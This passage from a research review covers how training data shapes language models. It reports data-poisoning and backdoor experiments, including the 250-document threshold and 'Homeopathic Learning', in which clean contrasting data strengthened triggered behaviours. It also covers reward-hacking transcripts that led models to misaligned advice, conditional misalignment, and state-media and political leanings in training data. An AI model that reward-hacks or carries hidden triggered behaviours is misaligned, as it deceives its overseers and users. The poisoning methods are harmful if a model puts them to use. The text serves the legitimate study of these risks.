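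*Phantom Transfer* also found a stronger effect in larger models. The researchers tried to teach Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to like each of 30 public figures, and they succeeded with more of the figures as model size increased. Rando and Tramèr, however, found the same 5% threshold in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, though those sizes are so close that comparing them is a weak test of the effect of scale.

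The usual explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. This might also help explain why 250 documents worked across such a wide range of model sizes. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, a model ten times larger could learn facts that were roughly 14 times rarer. When a model and its training set both grow tenfold, a fixed number of documents becomes only ten times rarer, so by this arithmetic the number needed should fall slightly.

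But this can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the number of documents needed at a fixed model size would rise in proportion to the data, but a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data barely changed it. A backdoor is also a single rule that takes little capacity to store, unlike biographies, which contain many unrelated facts that compete for capacity. For harmful behaviour, Bowen and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that larger models may lose their safety training more easily. They propose checking whether larger models also learn harmless behaviours faster, which would point to general learning ability instead.

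### Why 250 documents isn't a threshold for opinions

The 250 documents taught models to write gibberish after a rare trigger, which requires no new knowledge and no consistent viewpoint. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the setting as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also don't claim that their pretraining backdoors would survive the full process of turning a base model into a commercial assistant, and their small-scale tests suggest that later training can remove much of the effect.

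A general opinion has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, where the model can draw on many other documents that may support the opinion, oppose it or deal with a related subject. The 250 poisoned documents had no such competition, so their number is weak evidence of how many articles would change a model's usual view of immigration or religion, particularly if the view has to hold without any special phrase in the prompt.

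The number needed for an opinion could also be much smaller than 250. Bowen and colleagues taught models an untriggered political bias with at most 100 examples, or 2% of the fine-tuning data. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum score for bias against Biden. The other 98% of the data consisted of passages from books, which had nothing to do with the questions about Biden. Within the fine-tuning data, the subject itself may have acted as a context in which nearly all the answers were hostile. The result may therefore fit the rule that untriggered behaviour depends on share, although it looks like an exception.

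The pretraining data contained many other views of Biden, and these didn't prevent the change. Fine-tuning comes last and uses far less data, so 100 examples can have an effect that they probably wouldn't have among billions of pretraining documents. The test covered only new questions about the same politician. It doesn't show whether the models became more conservative on other subjects, as GPT-4.1 did after Graham and colleagues trained it on 200 right-leaning answers about economics.

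Teaching a model a false belief took more text, usually between 2,000 and 10,000 documents per claim in *Believe It or Not*. A model that uses and defends a claim is closer to holding an opinion than one that writes gibberish, but these experiments also used fine-tuning, and the researchers mixed in ordinary web pages rather than pages chosen to dispute the claims.

To produce an estimate for pretraining, an experiment would have to vary the number of documents that express an opinion separately from the number that dispute it. It would also have to test the model after the later stages of training, with questions that don't resemble the documents. None of these poisoning experiments does this for a political or moral view.

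## When added contrasting data strengthens a minority pattern

Clean text barely weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, and clean data can sometimes even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy supposedly makes it stronger. The effect depends on contrasting data, which are clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger.

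### A digit classifier with two possible rules

The simplest case is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues first trained it on correctly labelled images, then fine-tuned it on a set that included 500 poisoned ones. Each poisoned image showed a digit from 0 to 4 with a small white patch in the bottom right corner and was labelled 7. The set also contained 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch.

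Two rules fit the poisoned images equally well: "digits from 0 to 4 count as 7" and "digits with this patch count as 7". To find out which one the network had learned, the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Only the second rule labels these as 7, and the network classified just 9.8% of them as 7. It also classified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, so it had mostly learned the first rule.

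The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. These images contradicted the first rule but not the second. They lowered the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set from 20% to about 4%, yet the network now classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Without the patch, it made this mistake on at most 0.3% of them.

However, the same networks classified nearly all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, whether or not they were trained with the added images. For these digits, the added images only stopped the networks from misclassifying unpatched ones. Contrasting data can therefore seem to create a backdoor or only to narrow it, depending on which inputs the researcher tests.

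The effect depended on which data was added. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the error rate on patched digits fell to 6.2%. Every run had 1,500 updates, so longer training wasn't the cause either. The network saw each poisoned image only about 8 times in the diluted set, compared with 38 times in the undiluted one.

### Birds, number lists and reward hacking

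Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they reused the archaic bird names that had given GPT-4.1 a nineteenth-century persona. They trained the model on 600 requests for a bird, each preceded by the name "Michael" and answered with an archaic name. Afterward, 8.1% of the model's answers to general questions from "Michael" showed the persona. They then added 20,000 requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with bird names from the same 1838 book that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the average for the other two names never exceeded 6.1%.

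These rates are probably too high, because the judge model was lenient. In a blind check of 220 answers that the judge had counted as nineteenth-century, all from a second model, a human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained scattered archaic or historical details, but those details too appeared only in answers to Michael, so the difference between the names remains.

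Another experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, to the training data, the model answered 72.0% of Michael's questions in German.

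The third experiment tested a safety method. *Inoculation Prompting* describes training a model on examples that include an instruction to show an unwanted trait, then removing the instruction when people use the model. For example, researchers trained a model on answers all written in Spanish and in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still wrote in capitals.

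Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples were transcripts of reward hacking on minor tasks, paired with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The contrasting examples were honest answers to similar tasks, paired with an ordinary assistant prompt. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when it was given the training instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. With only 194 poisoned examples and 776 contrasting ones, the figure was 15.7%. In one such answer, the model advised a user to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery.

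| Experiment | Trigger present, no contrasting data | Trigger present, contrasting data added | Trigger absent, contrasting data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The reward-hacking effect is the smallest, and the method inflates it slightly. For each run, the researchers reported the highest rate across five stages, and by this measure even models trained only on clean examples scored 5.4%.

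### Training length, unrelated data and the trigger

In the German and bird experiments, adding data also meant training for longer. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned number lists alone, for as many steps as they used with the largest mixture, and it still gave no German answers. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. They didn't repeat the equal-steps check for the smaller mixtures, but the reward-hacking runs all had the same number of steps.

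Contrasting data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. After training on 600 archaic bird names and 20,000 contrasting examples, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With 100 archaic names, 20,500 contrasting examples and the same number of steps, the rate was 7.7%. In the German experiment, 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 contrasting ones taught the model nothing, while 500 produced an average rate of 18.0%.

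Unrelated data were much less effective. Replacing the contrasting number lists with general instructions and answers left the rate of German answers at 0%, and general data also failed to bring out the bird persona. In the reward-hacking experiment, four common datasets produced misalignment rates between 6.0% and 9.7%, so some of them may have provided a weak contrast. The closest contrast tended to work best. In sets of 5,000 bird examples with 4% poisoned, modern names for the same birds gave Qwen3-8B a persona rate of 60.1%, compared with 39.8% for old names still in use, most of which belong to other species.

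The trigger was also essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the users' names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment, the German answers disappeared in every version, including some in which their rate had been above 90%.

### Dividing the credit between task and trigger

In the poisoned number lists, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the examples don't show whether the trait belongs to continuing number lists or to Michael. Clarke and colleagues describe this ambiguity with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum to data and penalises large weights. One weight represents the task and the other the trigger.

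Any division of the trait between the two weights fits the poisoned examples equally well, so the penalty determines the division. The task involves the whole request and the format of the answer, while the trigger is a single name, so the researchers assume that the model represents the task much more strongly. A small weight on the task is then enough to account for the trait, and the penalty favours attributing the trait to the task. Ordinary chat questions don't ask for number lists, so a trait tied to that task doesn't appear in the answers.

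Contrasting examples contain the task without the trait, so they count against crediting the task and shift the credit to the trigger. The expected share of the trait that the model credits to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants a and c express the penalty as numbers of imaginary examples that don't show the trait, where a examples have only the task and c have only the trigger. Because the task is the stronger feature, a is much smaller than c.

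To illustrate the formula, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000. With q = 1, it gives these values:

| Contrasting examples (n_c) | L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 25,000 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 0.77 |

L is only an illustration. The researchers chose a and c to show the shape of the curve and didn't estimate them from the experiments, so a value of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model answers in German 74% of the time.

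The formula still accounts for several of the results. Unrelated data have q = 0, so adding more of them leaves L at 0.03. The upper limit, 1/(1 + c/n_p), depends on the number of poisoned examples. It falls from 0.77 with 5,000 poisoned examples to 0.25 with 500, which fits the finding that a backdoor needs a minimum number of them.

In a training set of fixed size, L is highest at an intermediate share of poisoned examples. In the German experiment, which used 30,000 examples in total, the rate was 0% when none or all were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A second set of runs peaked at 35% poisoned, with lower rates. The formula puts the peak at 50% if q = 1, so matching these results would require a q of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. That seems low for lists written in the same format for the same kind of request, so the formula predicts the shape of the curve better than the exact position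 of its peak.

Clarke and colleagues also measured how far the internal states of two of the German models had moved in the direction associated with answering in German. In the model trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was small for both Michael (100 on their scale) and other names (51). In the model trained on the mixture, it was 600 for Michael and close to zero for other names. This fits the idea that contrasting data makes the trait depend on the trigger rather than the task, although they measured only one model of each kind.

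### Results the formula doesn't explain

According to the formula, poisoned examples alone should never teach the backdoor, however many there are. But Gemma 3 began answering Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, and with 200,000 it did so every time. How the researchers made the lists also mattered. When they added Michael's name only after the other model had written the lists, 30,000 poisoned lists were enough for Qwen3-8B to answer him in German 28% to 70% of the time.

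The formula also implies that more examples of both kinds should always strengthen the backdoor, but another experiment contradicts this. When the number lists came from a misaligned model, the trained model's misalignment rate for Michael was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. The formula also doesn't account for batches. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average.

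The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates, made a large difference. Most runs used AdamW, which adapts the update size for each parameter. With a simpler optimizer, Gemma 3 never learned to answer in German, and Qwen3-8B showed the nineteenth-century persona about as often for other users as for Michael. The simpler optimizer may just have needed longer training.

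Apart from the digit classifier, nearly all the runs trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. In nine runs, the researchers fine-tuned all of Gemma 3's parameters. The model learned the German backdoor in all nine but later lost it completely in six. Nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of large models. All the poisoned data in these experiments were artificial.

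### Showing where a pattern doesn't hold

The poisoned number lists were consistent in one sense, because every list for Michael came from the model with the German instruction. That wasn't enough to tie the trait to Michael. The model also needed examples of responses to the same request from other people. A model learns that a pattern belongs to a group or context when other data show where the pattern doesn't hold.

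If every document in the toy corpus of flats and allotments came from the Alder Group, a model couldn't tell whether giving to the neediest applicant was the group's principle or the way the whole town shares things out. Adding documents in which other people give the same flat to the first applicant would show that the principle was the group's own, even though the group's view would then make up a smaller share of the corpus. This wouldn't make that view the model's usual answer, since in all four experiments the trait remained rare without the trigger.

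Contrasting data can also confine a trait to certain prompts when the model would otherwise show it everywhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title term for misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

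Dubiński and colleagues found a similar split after fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary assistant conversations. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When it was instructed to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the data and 25.0% with 90%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its behaviour in particular contexts, and that clean data mainly reverses the general change.

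Their results also qualify the earlier finding about insecure code written for a security class. GPT-4.1 models trained on such code seemed well aligned on standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

A model may learn a different context from the one its developers intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models nearly always said they were Hitler when given the instruction and almost never did without it. Some also said they were Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The models had apparently linked the persona more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning.

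Something similar may happen in commercial models, whose developers assemble fine-tuning data from many collections. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) argues that these collections show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show exactly when it should and shouldn't. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the sum and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers think some feature of the question triggered a habit of correcting users. They couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data, but they traced similar failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to patterns in its fine-tuning examples.

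## Which political and cultural minority views models take up

Most of the experiments so far used text that researchers had written or altered themselves. Ordinary political text is harder to study, partly because most companies don't publish their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The researchers traced this news from the web into training data and looked for its effects in the answers of commercial chatbots.

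The case is useful because the same view can be rare in one part of a training set and common in another. English dominates the training data of most large models, and news scripted in Beijing is a tiny part of that data as a whole, but it makes up a substantial share of the Chinese text about China's leaders.

### Official wording on the Chinese web

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to scripts written by the central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from archived web pages. They counted two documents as a match when their five-word sequences overlapped enough to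 suggest copying. Two assistants checked pairs just above this threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, while it stayed near the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. When the researchers ran the same search with a similar amount of text from the Chinese Wikipedia, only 0.13% of the documents matched.

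Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most of the documents weren't reprints and shared only some passages with the official articles, which suggests that standard official phrases have spread widely across the Chinese web. But a match doesn't show the document's stance, because a critic may quote an official phrase to attack it.

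OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of the same text in the models' output. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

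The openings of the official phrases had more possible continuations in CulturaX than those of the other phrases, so the official phrases weren't easier to guess. Waight and colleagues think the models memorised them because the state repeats its wording so often. But the openings of the official phrases were rarer in CulturaX, with a median of 89 appearances against 3,469 for the others. Repetition can therefore explain the result only if the companies' training data contained many more copies of the official phrases than CulturaX does. A model that completes a phrase has probably seen the wording, but that is a much weaker outcome than adopting the view.

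### Training a model on scripted news

To test for an effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the state had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
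- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, from which they had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned the saved versions and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions, most of them in English, so that the models could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China.

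After only 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so at the same number of examples. The paper gives these two results only in a graph. It also prints sample answers from the models trained on all 64,000 examples, summarised here:

| Added training text | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
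|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds concentrated power | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government may influence results |
| Scripted state news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

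The overall ranking of the three kinds of text holds for answers about autocracy but not for answers about elections, where the model trained on web text is less critical than the one trained on unscripted state news.

Some of the shift evidently comes from Chinese text in general, since even web text without recognisable official passages made the answers more favourable. Comparing scripted with unscripted news is more informative, because both came from the same state-controlled press and covered similar subjects. Scripted articles probably agree with one another more closely, because they follow central instructions. Consistency is therefore a plausible reason for their stronger effect, but the experiment can't confirm it, because scripted articles may also praise the government more strongly or repeat the same claims more often. The researchers didn't measure how well the articles agreed,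 and their topic categories were as broad as "business and finance".

A cleaner test would train one model on each of two sets of articles that are equally favourable and make each claim equally often. The articles in one set would all justify their praise with the same principle, while those in the other would give conflicting reasons. Any difference between the resulting models would then be much easier to attribute to consistency.

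Like Krestnikov's pair accuracy, the 80% figure doesn't measure how large the difference is. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own as positive or not, scripted news still had the largest effect. The researchers reached the same conclusions with a second model, Llama 3.1.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the experiment was unlike commercial training, in which official news is a small part of the Chinese text and appears alongside neutral and opposing material. Waight and colleagues replied that official news is not a small part of the documents about leaders and institutions. They accept that text a model sees late in training probably has more influence, and they present the experiment only as a demonstration of how official news could affect a model.

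### One model, two languages

Training on scripted news changed the Llama model's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. The effect was also strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese, but weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. English answers also shifted, but less. If commercial models were trained on similar text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

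Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which had been written in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

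With language models as judges, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. More capable models might keep the two languages' views further apart, but four models from two companies are too few to establish that.

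Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. The models may have learned a wider outlook in which a favourable view of China goes with a favourable view of its partners, much like the linked views in Graham and colleagues' experiments. Alternatively, Chinese text may just describe Russia and North Korea favourably, in which case the models learned each view separately. The audit's results are consistent with both explanations.

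### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison for 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its media probably supply much of the political text in the language. The researchers asked four commercial models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with a press freedom index.

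The less free a country's press, the more often answers in the national language were more favourable to its government than answers in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were similar or slightly more critical. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave similar results, except for one model in the comparison with Chinese. When the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. A tendency among speakers of some languages to write more positively about everything wouldn't explain why the effect was largely specific to their own governments.

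Another check, closer to the question of consistency, used an index of how far a country's media can deliver a single coherent political doctrine. Models were again more favourable in the languages of countries that scored high. But the results were similar for an index of freedom of expression and for measures of how governments regulate and censor the internet. A state that controls its media tends to promote a single doctrine, restrict expression and censor the internet, so the comparison can't show that coherence has an effect of its own.

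The four models are now old, but *Cross-National Audit*, an online companion to the paper, reports the same relationship in newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the paper, the audit used panels of six judge models to score most of the answers and left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the results for DeepSeek rest on a smaller and probably less sensitive set of questions.

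### Adding praise or removing criticism

These results show what models produce in countries with controlled media, but not which part of the control matters. Waight and colleagues point out that a state can both publish large amounts of its own text and remove text that criticises it. Suppose the web contains 100 documents that praise a government and 100 that criticise it. Publishing another 100 favourable documents raises the favourable share from 50% to 67%. Deleting 50 of the critical documents instead also raises it to 67%. A model that matches frequencies would end up with the same probabilities in both cases, although the number of favourable documents doubles only in the first.

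Censorship also makes the surviving text more consistent, because it removes documents that disagree. It therefore changes a viewpoint's share of the text and its consistency together, and an audit of finished models can't separate their effects. Scripted news in the Llama experiment had an effect without any censorship of other documents, so publishing alone can be enough, at least under those conditions.

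Other explanations don't involve the state's own writing. People who fear punishment may avoid criticising their government online. Where the press is free, newspapers compete for readers, who often prefer negative news, which could explain the more critical answers in some national languages. Developers may also do most of their later training in English, which could change a model's English answers more than its answers in other languages. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results together. The argument is reasonable, but the link to commercial models remains an inference, because nobody outside the companies can retrain those models without the official text.

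### The political leaning of open training data

The open model OLMo 2 was released with its complete datasets, so researchers can examine its training data directly. For *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from each stage of its training and had another language model label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the text labeled neutral had no political content.

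| Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Final pretraining, on higher-quality text | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12 |
| Training on preferences | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The classifier's labels are imperfect. On hand-labelled news articles, it scored 71% on a measure that combines precision and recall, although it did better on a sample of the pretraining documents. Random errors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap between left and right, but the classifier could exaggerate the gap if it systematically mistook neutral text for left-leaning text.

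The researchers also asked the models about eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. The models' stances correlated strongly with the predominant stances in the training data (r = 0.90). This would be expected if models adopt the more frequent view, but eight issues are too few for a precise correlation, and the left- and right-leaning documents also differed in their sources. Among the most common sources, news outlets supplied 11% to 14% of the left-leaning pretraining documents but 1% to 7% of the right-leaning ones, which came more often from blogs. Left-leaning documents may have had more influence than their share suggests if the preference for newspaper-style text that Li and colleagues found extends to opinions, but nobody has tested this.

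Ceron and colleagues also did not measure how consistent each side was. They describe a recognisable outlook on both sides. Left-leaning documents tended to call for urgent, science-guided action and greater equality, while right-leaning ones stressed stability, sovereignty and cautious reform. These descriptions do not show how often documents on the same side contradicted each other.

A high correlation could also arise if models and their training data both reflected the opinions of the public. Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had given their view of each case in an earlier survey. For instance, 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the court that states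 couldn't ban religious gatherings during the pandemic.

The researchers put each case to eight models 30 times, using six wordings. They then used keywords to find relevant documents in five pretraining datasets and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The models' answers were strongly related to the leaning of the pretraining documents but had no strong relationship with public opinion. A view that many people hold but few write about may therefore have little influence on a model.

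This method also has limits. It averages the ratings for each case, so a dataset split evenly between strong supporters and opponents gets the same score as one full of lukewarm documents. Only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo, had trained on exactly the dataset the researchers examined. The model that rated the documents came from the same family as two of the tested models, and any political bias they shared could have made those two seem closer to their data. In a check of 80 documents, its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (rank correlation of 0.68).

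### What later training changes

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage of OLMo 2's training, by the widest margin in supervised fine-tuning. The finished model's leaning could therefore have come from either pretraining or the later stages. Shanshan Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' views of the court cases and their post-training data. This suggests that the views came from pretraining, although a test on 32 cases could miss a modest effect of post-training.

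Waight and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence that pretraining matters. Every version of the Llama model received the same fine-tuning on general instructions, and the differences between them remained. But when the researchers translated those instructions into Chinese, the added text had a smaller effect on answers to Chinese questions. Later training can evidently weaken what a model learned before, even when the instructions aren't chosen for their politics, and the language of that training seems to matter.

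Graham et al. and Bowen et al. showed that targeted training can shift a model's political leaning much more than ordinary post-training does, with 200 examples or fewer. Their results are consistent with the weak relationship between political leaning and ordinary post-training data, which contains little politics. In the OLMo 2 data, political documents were about four times as common in pretraining as in the later stages. Together, the studies suggest that pretraining sets a model's usual political leaning unless its developer deliberately trains it on political answers. This is an inference, because none of the studies varied both stages in the same model.

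DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Waight and colleagues compared its answers about China with GPT-4o's, and a judge found DeepSeek's more favourable for 99% of the questions, whether they were in Chinese or English. A difference this large in English can't come only from the language of the question. DeepSeek may have pretrained the model on more official text, trained it afterwards to meet the Chinese government's requirements, or done both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to apply two kinds of later training to each of two differently pretrained models and compare the four results.

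### Views on request and views by default

A model that praises the Chinese government in Chinese and criticises it in English has no single default view. The model draws on the documents that the question most resembles, and the language of the question determines which ones those are, as the Alder Group's name does in the toy corpus. The user hasn't asked for an official view, and may not know that asking in another language would produce a different answer.

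Framing can have a similar effect within one language. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models reversed their stance on disputes between the United States and China when the prompt's wording favoured the opposite side. VAL-Bench (2025) tests for such reversals on a larger scale, using about 115,000 pairs of prompts that present controversies described in Wikipedia from opposing sides. A judge model scores whether the two answers express the same underlying values, and the scores varied widely between models. Refusals complicate the comparison because a model that declines to answer both prompts shows neither a contradiction nor a stable view.

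A high score on VAL-Bench means that a model's answers agree with each other, but not necessarily that its training documents did. A model could score high because it learned one consistent viewpoint, because it follows the majority on every issue, or because its developer trained it to stay neutral. The test therefore can't show why a model holds a view, but it can show whether a single question fairly measures that view.

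A model's ability to voice a view on request also matters in practice. In a sample of 98 conversations between Chinese-speaking users and ChatGPT about Chinese politics, Waight and colleagues found that 47% asked it to write something, such as a school essay, while 30% asked for information or an opinion. A user who wants an essay in the official style needs a model that has learned that style well, regardless of what the model would say by default.

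### Which minority views survive

The best evidence that minority views influence models' ordinary answers comes from views that dominate their own language. State media are an unusual example, since few minorities can publish through hundreds of newspapers or silence their critics. Waight and colleagues also examined a less political subject, the ages at which 59 countries recommend childhood vaccines. They asked models in each country's main language for the right age, and looked at recommendations that differed from the American ones. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own recommendation 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and almost 17% of the time if 98% did.

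The model was therefore about twice as likely to give a country's own recommendation if that country had a language nearly to itself. But the chance was still low, and the American schedule was the most common answer overall, whatever the language. A country's official schedule is about as consistent as a stance can be, but models still usually gave the schedule that was probably more frequent in their training data as a whole. Language only partly separates contexts, perhaps because models use many of the same parameters for all of them.

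A distinctive voice offers a different kind of protection, because it can mark a view as belonging to one group, as the user's name did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. If a religious or political community writes in a widely shared language but uses its own vocabulary, a model may easily imitate it when a prompt sounds like the community. By the same reasoning, the community's views would seldom appear in answers to people who write differently. No study has tested this on real communities.

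A model can also learn a minority view if many documents express it. Right-leaning documents were only 1.5% of the main pretraining sample for OLMo 2, but the full dataset is so large that this share amounts to an enormous number of texts. That is enough for a model to learn such a view and express it on request, even if its default answers lean the other way. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that a model may not learn the views of a small community well enough to express them even on request.

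Government critics who write in a censored language are in the weakest position. Texts giving the official view outnumber theirs in that language, and the state removes some of what they publish. Their arguments may survive in English or other languages the state doesn't censor, and a model may be able to state them when asked. Going by the audits, though, people who ask in the critics' own language are the least likely to receive those arguments by default.

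## What this means for selecting and filtering training data

Developers, like state censors, help decide which text a model learns from. They remove, add and label documents before training, and these choices affect the same properties that the experiments varied.

| Tool | What it changes | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Count, and the share of widely copied views | Rare facts lose repetition that helps a model learn them |
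| Removing content | Count and share | The remaining text agrees more |
| Adding text for a wanted view | Count and share | Consistency rises too if one description guides all the new text |
| Adding rebuttals | Share | The disputed claim appears more often |
| Labelling sources | Context | A view may appear only when the prompt resembles its label |

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication can raise or lower a minority view's share of the data, depending on which side's documents are copies. Suppose 60 of 100 documents on a question give the usual answer and 40 dissent. If 51 of the 60 reprint the same news agency story, deduplication leaves ten usual documents and raises the dissenting share to 80%. If instead the dissenters all reprint one manifesto, only one dissenting document remains, and the share falls below 2%. Whether removing the copies is fair depends on whether each one expresses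 its publisher's own view. Websites that automatically repost an article add no new opinion, but congregations that each publish the same creed are stating what they believe.

Deduplication should weaken a campaign that relies on exact copies, but it would miss much of the official Chinese wording that Waight and colleagues traced, because most of the documents containing that wording shared only some passages with the official articles. Deduplication also makes rare facts harder to learn, since Gu and colleagues' models needed repetition to learn them.

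### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed key terms from papers on the subject and dropped every pretraining document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

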